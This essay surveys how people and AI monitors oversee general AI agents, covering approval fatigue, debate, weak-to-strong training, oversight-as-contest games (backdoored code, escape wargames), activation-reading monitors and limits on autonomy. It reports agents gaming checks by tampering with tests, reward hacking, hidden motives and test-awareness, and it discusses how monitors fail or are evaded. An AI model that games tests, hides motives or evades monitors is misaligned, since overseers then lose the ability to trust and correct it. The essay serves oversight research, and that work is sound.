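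Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had little reason to protect a test environment that contained none of their own work, and people may well take more care with their employer's systems. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and low stakes alone don't explain why their performance got worse as they received more requests.

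The chance of stopping a harmful action is the chance that someone reviews it multiplied by the chance that the reviewer recognizes it:

| What the company reviews | Reviewers | Chance of review | Stopped, if reviewers recognize 13.6% | Stopped, if reviewers recognize 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 17 | 100% | 13.6% | 80% |
| A random 5% | 1 | 5% | 0.7% | 4% |
| The riskiest 5%, with a good ranking | 1 | 90% | 12.2% | 72% |

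At the testers' recognition rate, adding sixteen reviewers raises the chance of stopping the action from 12.2% to 13.6%. Better recognition would raise it far more, provided the ranking is good. The calculation favors the ranking, though, because it ignores the possibility that a reviewer who mostly sees false alarms will stop paying attention. If the agents take one harmful action a week, that reviewer approves nearly 4,000 harmless actions in a 40-hour week for every harmful one.

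### Records that look reasonable

A reviewer can see a dangerous command on the screen, but can catch other mistakes only by comparing the agent's account of its work with what happened. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that browses the web and records each step. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed a record that the agent had added three items to an online shopping cart, when it had added only two.

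Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed an interface that sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Groups of 12 are too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Still, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and language models are very good at producing text that seems reasonable.

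### Loss of skill

Bainbridge's prediction that operators lose their skills has some support from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else, such as a change in workload, may have caused part of the fall.

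Mitchell and colleagues cite this study among others and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, much of which concerns people who use AI for their own tasks, such as writing essays, rather than people who supervise agents. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by noting that a search engine returns documents for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions. They also warn that a feedback loop could form if developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train on them, because tired reviewers could then teach agents to write confident, easily skimmed plans.

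The loss of human skill is harder to contain when an AI agent is general. An AI tool for colonoscopy can erode one skill, and a hospital can set aside some examinations for doctors to practice without the tool. If a company gives one agent the routine work of ten departments, there may be nobody left in those departments who has recently done the work they have to check.

### How people supervise agents in practice

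For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched the agent while it worked. Several treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Both shortcuts save a lot of time, but passing tests don't show that the code is correct if the agent has tampered with them.

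Reviewing the agent's code is slow because the developers didn't write it. One developer spent a long time on a change as small as a font size. Each correction by the agent can also alter other parts of the program, so the reviewer has to start again. Developers took more care when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

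Usage data show a similar move away from step-by-step approval. Anthropic reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of uninterrupted work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

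This interpretation is plausible, but an interruption shows only that the user noticed something, and nobody counted the problems users missed. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that developers relied on rough cues, such as an unusually long running time. An agent that makes a bad decision quickly and reports it without any sign of trouble would give users none of these cues.

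People are also less involved in harder work. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Claude Code partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps only when the agent recognizes its own uncertainty, so it doesn't prevent confident mistakes and wouldn't protect against an agent that preferred not to be stopped. All these figures come from one company's products in late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude classified much of the data.

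### Better decisions and fewer of them

If reviewers' attention runs out after a few dozen requests, the obvious remedy is to send them fewer. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to perform individual actions. Users evidently engage more with plans, although many rejections may reflect a change of preference rather than a danger averted. An agent may also depart from an approved plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore combines plan previews with confirmation of any step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope, and with a way to interrupt the agent or take over. It recommends deciding explicitly how to supervise each sensitive type of action, including payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders.

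Deliberate friction can make reviewers more careful with the decisions left to them. Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI system's advice, for example by deciding for themselves first. These designs reduced overreliance compared with explaining the advice. But people liked the most effective designs least, which gives companies that sell agents a commercial reason to leave them out.

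Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. A company could use the results to replace the 13.6% in the calculation with its own figure, and could give reviewers who miss errors a break or retraining. But the figure would apply only to the kinds of error the company plants, and a reviewer who is good at spotting tax mistakes may be bad at spotting dangerous code. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes.

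They also recommend breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. The decline within testers' sessions is a good reason for breaks. Training seems less promising as a remedy for automation bias, which has persisted in experiments even after training. Practice can preserve a specialist's knowledge, but nobody can stay in practice in fifty occupations. Overseeing a general agent therefore requires a pool of reviewers and a reliable way to send each decision to the right one.

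When an agent's actions can be undone, people have to get fewer decisions right in advance. A company can hold outgoing emails for an hour, move deleted files to an archive and keep earlier versions of every record. One reviewer can then check a finished batch and reverse it if it contains mistakes. This works only if someone notices a mistake before the emails are sent or other work depends on the changed records. If an agent corrupted a customer database on Monday, restoring Sunday's copy on Friday would also erase every legitimate order placed since. Some actions, such as revealing a trade secret to an outsider, cannot be undone at all.

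### Earning autonomy

Many companies and policy experts now favour graduated autonomy, in which an agent starts under close supervision and its overseers relax the approval requirements as it proves reliable. Employers treat new staff in much the same way. Overseers can also combine plan reviews, approval of risky steps, monitoring and checks by other AI systems according to how risky and reversible an action is. Graduated autonomy is better than granting full autonomy on the first day or requiring approval forever.

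It is hard to decide which tasks an agent has shown it can do reliably. Suppose it completes 9,900 invoices without a mistake and gets 5 out of 100 contracts wrong. Its overall failure rate is 0.05%, but its failure rate on contracts is 5%. Because agents' abilities are so uneven, reviewers can infer little about its work on contracts from its perfect record on invoices.

A company can keep a separate record for each type of work. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure per type, so 50 types would require 150,000 tasks. If a specialist spent ten minutes checking each task, the checks would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve working years. A large company could afford this for its most common types of work, but it might wait years to collect 3,000 examples of the rare ones. A single job, such as the payroll transfer, can also include several types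 of work.

A good record is also weaker evidence that an agent will behave well than that it is competent, because the agent earned it under supervision, when misconduct would probably have failed. Overseers can reduce the risk by relaxing approval requirements for one type of action at a time, continuing to check a random sample of actions, and restoring the old requirements whenever the agent gets new tools.

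Reviewers also have to decide what to do when the model behind an agent changes. OpenAI and Anthropic released new flagship models within weeks of each other in November 2026. A company that switches an agent to one of these models keeps the agent's name, tools and permissions, even though it granted that access based on the old model's performance.

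## Using AI systems to supervise more capable ones

People can't read everything that agents do, so developers already leave much of the checking to AI systems. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts after its cybersecurity incidents, a simple first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, a person would have needed more than 75 working years to review them. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use inside their own companies, and developers often build these monitors from their own models.

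An AI overseer reads fast enough, but it must also judge well, and the agents that most need oversight are usually the newest and most capable. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a weaker overseer, human or AI, supervise a more capable AI system. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the problem to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, published years before language models could work as agents.

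The main reason to hope that overseers can supervise more capable AI systems is that judging work can be easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 works. But judging a company's plan to enter a new market may take as much knowledge as writing it. For such work the overseer needs help, and researchers have looked for ways to get it from AI systems without having to trust them.

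### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and respond to each other's points. A weaker judge picks the winner, and training rewards that system. Suppose one system argues that an insurance contract covers flood damage and the other argues that it doesn't. The judge hasn't read the 200-page contract. But if the second system points to an exclusion on page 140, the first has to explain why it doesn't apply, and the judge only needs to read that page. Honest argument is the best way to win if lies are harder to defend than to expose.

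Early results on debate were mixed. In 2022, short debates about a written passage did not make human judges more accurate. In 2023, debate did better than "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it, but the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues let judges see everything the debaters could see in 2024, the advantage shrank, so some of the earlier gain probably came from debaters finding the right quotation.

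Consultancy was also easy to beat because researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both advantages. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it, and a critic could agree or disagree. The judge, a weaker model, saw the whole problem and the proposed solution. In three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made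 no difference.

Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on debate. The study also found that the back-and-forth added nothing measurable, and that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit with less compute.

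Results with human judges are more encouraging, though modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development, then to choose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. But random guessing on the second choice would also have raised accuracy from 41.3%, to about 50%. When the second question concerned a related point that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was too small a change to distinguish from chance.

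Debate did not reliably help weaker AI judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that their results support debate with human judges but cast doubt on fully automated oversight.

These experiments used debate only to reach a verdict, whereas Irving and colleagues meant it as a way to train models. Evidence on training is only starting to appear. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than standard training on an AI judge's ratings. Wells and colleagues used a weaker judge to train debaters in mathematics. The debaters became more accurate but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

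### Smaller questions and AI critics

Decomposition divides a task into parts small enough to judge, whereas debate narrows a disagreement to a point the judge can check. Suppose an agent writes a 300-page plan for a water treatment plant. The overseer can't judge the plan as a whole but can ask whether the rainfall figures are right and whether the pumps can handle the flow. An AI helper answers each question, splitting it further if necessary, and the overseer combines the answers.

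In iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, an overseer answers a hard question by combining a helper model's answers to its parts. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly. This model becomes the helper for the next round, so the overseer can answer harder questions each time. Recursive reward modelling applies a similar idea to scoring. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a hierarchy of models that score work, in which other models supervise the scorers and human judgment is the ultimate basis.

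An AI critic can help with any of the parts. In experiments published in 2022 and 2024, model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. In the 2022 experiments, larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize, but they were also better critics. Whether critics can help people keep up with more capable models depends on which of these effects is stronger, and that could differ between kinds of work.

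Decomposition works best when someone can check the answer to each part. In mathematics, for example, a developer can reward a model for each correct step in an argument. The evidence for step-by-step supervision comes mainly from mathematics and coding, but much of an agent's work has no steps that can be checked this way. Mistakes can also occur between the parts, like the rounded working hours in the payroll transfer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls it premature to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and step-by-step supervision for agents in commercial use, which seems right.

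### Training on a weaker model's labels

Debate and decomposition are meant to improve the overseer's judgments. In weak-to-strong training, researchers instead rely on the stronger model to learn the right thing from imperfect judgments. They train a small model on a task with correct answers, have it label new examples, and then train a larger model on those labels, some of which are wrong. The small model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do.

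In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that the larger student can outperform its teacher. Their explanation was that the student already has much of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and the labels mainly bring it out. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of small open models on 15 language tasks:

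| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The teacher does better than the untrained student because it has already practised the task. After training, the student closes a little under half of the gap between its teacher and a student trained on correct labels. It also learns things from the teacher that it would not have learned from correct labels. It correctly answered 42% of the questions that the teacher got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong.

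Newer work tries to close the rest of the gap by discarding bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to estimate which of the weak teacher's labels are right, and *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the more reliable labels for training models to check biological reasoning. *Trust Functions* also warns that the teacher's errors do far more damage when the new examples differ from those the teacher learned on, because confidently wrong labels can stop the student from learning the task at all. A general agent would often face such examples because its work changes constantly.

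Consistent errors by a supervisor are a bigger worry than random ones because they give the more capable system a pattern to learn. For example, if the supervisor always gives high marks to reports that sound confident, the system can learn to sound confident. Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of error in an experiment because they have the correct answers, but real overseers of a more capable system would not have them.

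### Oversight as a contest

None of these experiments shows how quickly oversight weakens as the capability gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by treating oversight as a game between an overseer model, "Guard", and a model that tries to get past it, "Houdini".

They rated the models with Elo scores, which chess organizations use to rank players. If the Guard's score is $E_G$ and Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

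$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal players each win half the time. A Guard that is 400 points behind wins one game in 11, or 9%.

Every model gets separate scores as Guard and as Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues compared these scores with the model's general capability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They expected each game score to stay flat at first as general capability increases, then rise, then level off. A toddler who gets slightly cleverer still loses every game of chess. Past some threshold, extra ability produces more wins, until there is nothing left to gain, as with two perfect players of tic-tac-toe. The pattern appeared in a simple counting game, where the models stopped improving once they had found the best strategy.

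The four oversight games were more complicated:

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general capability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the secret killer among them | Helps both, Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the true side | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a harmful change hidden in a program | Helps both, Houdinis more | 10.0% |
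| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Helps Guards, hardly affects Houdinis | 9.4% |

The figures in the last column are calculated from the fitted lines, assuming that models of intermediate capability can help with the oversight. Debate has by far the highest figure, but its 51.7% is barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the other games, random players almost never win.

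The third column matters more for the future. In Debate, progress in AI makes overseers better without making the debaters more persuasive. In Backdoor Code, progress helps the attacker more than the overseer. This is less alarming than it sounds, because more capable models were better at producing backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot. Developers can look for oversight methods in which progress helps the overseer more, as in Debate, and which also give the overseer an initial advantage.

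The percentages are not estimates for real agents. The researchers told the models to behave deceptively, and an agent that role-plays an escape may not be able to carry one out. The programs in Backdoor Code were short, and the hidden changes were often obvious to people. The models date from early 2025 or before, and Chatbot Arena scores reflect people's preferences as well as the models' abilities.

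### Chains of overseers

An overseer might still supervise a much more capable agent through intermediate models. People could use a trusted model to oversee a slightly more capable one and, if that goes well, trust the second model to oversee a third. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight.

An illustrative example shows what such a chain can and can't do. Suppose the final agent is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and the game gives the overseer an advantage worth 400 points. A step then succeeds with probability

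$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

where $d$ is the gap in capability at that step minus 400. Dividing the 800 points into equal steps gives:

| Steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |
| 16 | 50 | 88% | 13% |

Dividing oversight into smaller steps makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. An overseer succeeds only 91% of the time even when it is as capable as the system it oversees, so each step multiplies the whole chain's chance of success by at most 0.91. Using four steps instead of one still raises the overall chance of success, because each step is easier, but using more than four does not raise it further.

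A larger advantage for the overseer would raise the chain's success rate but would hardly change the best number of steps. Engels and colleagues prove that as this advantage grows without limit, the best number of steps for an 800-point gap approaches about 4.6. With no advantage, adding steps would lower the success rate, from 1% with one step to 0.8% with two.

The calculation multiplies the success rates, so it assumes that the steps are independent and that an overseer approved at one step is as dependable at the next as the original trusted model. Engels and colleagues warn that errors could build up or shrink along the chain. Suppose each approved model keeps a small flaw that its overseer missed, lowering the success rate by another five points at each step after the first. Four steps would then succeed at rates of 76%, 71%, 66% and 61%, and the whole chain would succeed 22% of the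 time instead of 33%. If success at one step made success at the next more likely, the chain would do better than the table's estimates.

A company would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of agents. If a failed chain meant a permanent loss of control, the risk would accumulate. With a 1% chance of failure per generation and a new generation every three months, the chance of still being in control would fall to one half after about 17 years. With the four-step chain in the table, it would fall below one half in the first generation.

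### An overseer for every domain

Engels and colleagues summarize general capability in one number, which can hide an overseer's weakness in particular domains. Suppose an overseer is 100 Elo points behind a general agent on average and has no built-in advantage. If the gap were the same everywhere, the overseer would succeed 36% of the time in every domain. But with the same average, the overseer could be 100 points ahead in coding and 300 behind in tax law, and would then succeed 64% of the time in coding and 15% in tax law. Its skill with code would be little help to a user who needs a tax return.

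With a narrow agent, a developer can build a specialized overseer that is better than the agent at its one job. A general agent needs an overseer that can keep up with it in every kind of work it does, including uses that people think of after its release. The conditions Elasky and colleagues found for useful critiques would have to hold in each domain. A judge can test a critic's claim about a program by working through an example, but it may have no way to test a claim about a virus or a foreign legal system. Elasky and colleagues studied only tasks a computer can grade, and they leave open whether critics would help with other tasks.

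An obvious answer is to use an overseer as broad and capable as the agent, which in practice means another leading language model. Goel and colleagues found a difficulty with this. They start from an existing measure of how far two models make the same mistakes:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 82%. If the observed share is 91%, then $k$ is 0.5, halfway between unrelated and identical. The two models are then both wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%. When one is wrong, the other is right only 45% of the time, compared with 90% for an unrelated model.

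The paper's own measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), has the same form but refines both terms. It no longer counts two models as agreeing when they choose different wrong answers, and it uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not only its top choice.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models, working without an answer key, mark 39 models' answers to thousands of exam questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is legitimate, since good judges resemble good test-takers, who earn higher marks. But after adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice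 version of the test. Not letting models judge their own answers therefore doesn't remove the bias.

A model also learns less from a teacher that is similar to it. In the weak-to-strong experiments, the more alike the teacher and student were on a task, the less the student gained (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for differences in accuracy).

The most worrying result is that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its own group. The questions were multiple choice, the models are now old, and nobody knows what causes the trend. But the results of Humanity's First Exam suggest that newer models still share some blind spots. As the best models make fewer mistakes, people have more reason to leave the checking to other models, which may become less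 likely to notice the mistakes that remain.

Adding more overseers may not solve this. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven AI judges who voted or discussed the question, and no arrangement significantly improved the group's accuracy. Panels of people did improve, with the accuracy of their weighted votes rising from 45.8% to 65.3% after a debate. One possible reason is that the AI judges shared errors, though they also often started with much higher accuracy and so had less to gain.

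### Monitors that read internal activity

All of these overseers judge what a model writes, which may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on tools for near-term safety work, including some that inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a text and producing the next word. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, as it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

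Activations mean nothing to a human reader, so Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to translate them. They start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training rewards both for a close match. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation, the quality of the match is

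$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The trained pairs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. To keep the text readable, the researchers first train the copies on ordinary summaries and then penalize the verbalizer for drifting too far. They also edit the descriptions to test whether they reflect what the model is doing. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the description mentioned a planned rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, turned the change back into numbers and added it to the model's activity. The model then switched its rhyme about half the time, so the descriptions do capture some of what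 it is doing, but imprecisely.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor using the tool's descriptions discovered a model's hidden motive 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools. Anthropic had trained the model to have this motive, and the auditor did not see the training data. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of cases had descriptions showing signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this down. Such signs appeared in less than 1% of real conversations.

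A translator made from a copy of the agent starts with the agent's knowledge of every subject, which is useful for overseeing a general agent. But it is also the most similar overseer possible, so it may not mention things the agent fails to notice.

The translator's descriptions also contain invented details. Anthropic found some that quoted phrases missing from the text given to the model. A reader can catch these errors by checking the text, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm their findings with other methods. The translator also generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads, which made it too expensive for large-scale monitoring in May 2026.

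Other methods of reading activations are simpler. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations, so an overseer can ask about a particular concern. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) uses probes, which are small detectors trained to recognize one pattern of activity. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, says its probes detect reward hacking in real time and at scale. A probe needs little enough compute to run constantly, but it detects only the kind of misconduct it was trained to find. A written description could reveal a problem nobody had thought to look for. That ability is more valuable when an agent does many kinds of work.

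Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translation tools in production, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. They can still help an overseer choose which of an agent's actions to investigate, though a description with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence that the agent is behaving well.

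## Limiting the generality, autonomy or access of agents

If neither people nor other AI systems can reliably supervise a general agent, developers could build systems that need less supervision. Researchers have proposed systems that lack an agent's breadth, goals or freedom to act, but each of these is part of what makes agents worth buying.

### Many services instead of one agent

The engineer Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could become able to do every task without any single agent that does them all. He called this "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS) and defined a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a contract is a service under this definition, but making a company as rich as possible is not, because no amount of money or time would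 finish the job.

In Drexler's view, a service can have a narrow task and limited resources but still have broad knowledge. A good translator, for example, has to know a lot about engineering, history and law. The collection of services as a whole is general, and it includes services that develop new ones.

Drexler later described an "open agency" for large projects such as building a factory. Several models propose plans in response to a prompt, and other models compare and criticize them. People choose a plan, and separate agents carry out its parts, each with its own budget and schedule. Other systems monitor the work so that people can revise the plan. The planning models receive the goal only as a prompt, so they have no lasting reason to defend it. Because the plan must be written out for other systems to follow, people can also read it and reject it if it is poorly explained.

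An open agency takes time and coordination, and the people in it need enough expertise to choose well. It also works best when the critics make different mistakes, but Drexler allows a single very capable model to fill every role, and even models from different companies share many errors. The 2019 report argues that collusion between AI advisers is fragile and easy to disrupt, but advisers can miss the same problems without colluding.

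AI has also developed differently from what many readers of the report imagined, which was a separate model trained from scratch for each job. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, points out that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The same model can now translate, write code and plan, so the boundary around a service usually lies in the surrounding software, where someone can change it in an afternoon.

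### A predictor with no goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose removing an AI's goals instead of narrowing its abilities. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to bring about any outcome. One of its two parts would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. It would be trained to treat human writing as evidence to explain, whereas a language model learns to imitate it.

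The system would not commit to its favourite theory. It would weight each theory $T$ by how probable the data make it:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{data}) = \sum_T P(\text{answer} \mid T)\,P(T \mid \text{data})$$

Suppose a system is asked whether a new chemical process will cause an explosion. One theory, with a 90% probability of being right, implies that it can't. Another, with a 10% probability, implies a 50% chance. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would report no danger, but weighting both theories by their probabilities gives a 5% chance of an explosion.

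Scientists could use such a system directly. It could also act as a guardrail for ordinary agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate is above a set limit. The limit has to account for how many actions the agent takes. If an agent takes 2,000 actions, each with an independent one in 10,000 chance of causing harm, there is an 18% chance that at least one causes harm.

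The guardrail therefore needs accurate estimates of very small probabilities in every field the agent works in. Bengio has said that it must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, which makes it expensive. A predictor is also easy to turn into an agent, because a program could repeatedly query it for the action most likely to achieve some goal and then carry out that action. Although the proposal removes the danger that the system itself has a bad goal, someone could still supply one.

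Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors. LawZero planned to demonstrate the method on existing open models, then persuade governments, donors or companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models. The 2025 paper presents a research plan and the reasons for it, but no working system. Experiments are needed to determine whether a predictor trained this way would stay free of goals as it became more capable.

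### Where to draw a line

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, interprets "AGI" as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues for prohibiting systems that are high in all three. He would allow systems that are high in only one or two. AlphaGo would be acceptable because it is narrow, and a very capable chatbot because it does nothing on its own.

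Aguirre would enforce this mainly by limiting computing power, with a cap of $10^{27}$ operations for training a model and $10^{20}$ operations per second for running it. Developers of systems that combine the three properties would also face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Computing power is easier to measure than generality, which has no accepted scale. But it is an indirect measure, and a fixed cap gets weaker as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model trained at the cap four years from now would match one that would need 81 times the cap today.

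Aguirre's proposal is appealing because it would leave most of AI's valuable uses alone. It would be more disruptive now than when he wrote it, because companies sell agents that come close to combining autonomy, breadth and intelligence. A strict version would probably require withdrawing some of those products, or at least limiting them. Autonomy is also easier to add than the other two properties. Breadth and intelligence take an expensive training run, while a developer can make a finished model more autonomous by changing the program around it. Adding a small program could therefore be enough to turn a legal chatbot that only answers questions into a prohibited system.

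*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025) focuses only on autonomy. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face divide AI systems into five levels. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between set paths. At the third, it chooses which tools to use, and at the fourth, how many steps to take. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and her colleagues argue that risks to people's safety, privacy and security increase with each level, because people give up more control, and that the benefits of the fifth level don't justify its risks.

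Their most vivid evidence is a false alarm from 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and officers discovered the error by checking other warning systems. This is a good argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons but a weaker one for everyday agents, because the officers had independent data and knew how much depended on their answer. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study had neither advantage.

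The top level of autonomy is also hard to prohibit, because ordinary coding agents routinely write and run new code. A coding agent in a sealed test environment differs from one on a company's live servers in what its code can reach, so a rule against full autonomy needs a second rule about access.

### Whether tools can compete with agents

All these proposals face the objection that people will choose agents anyway. In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as an example to argue for tools over agents. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool displays the result while an agent carries it out. Google Maps suggests a route, which the driver can ignore.

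The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that agents will win on both economics and intelligence. The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits how much the rest can speed it up. If human approval accounts for a share $h$ of the time and the machine's part becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

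$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

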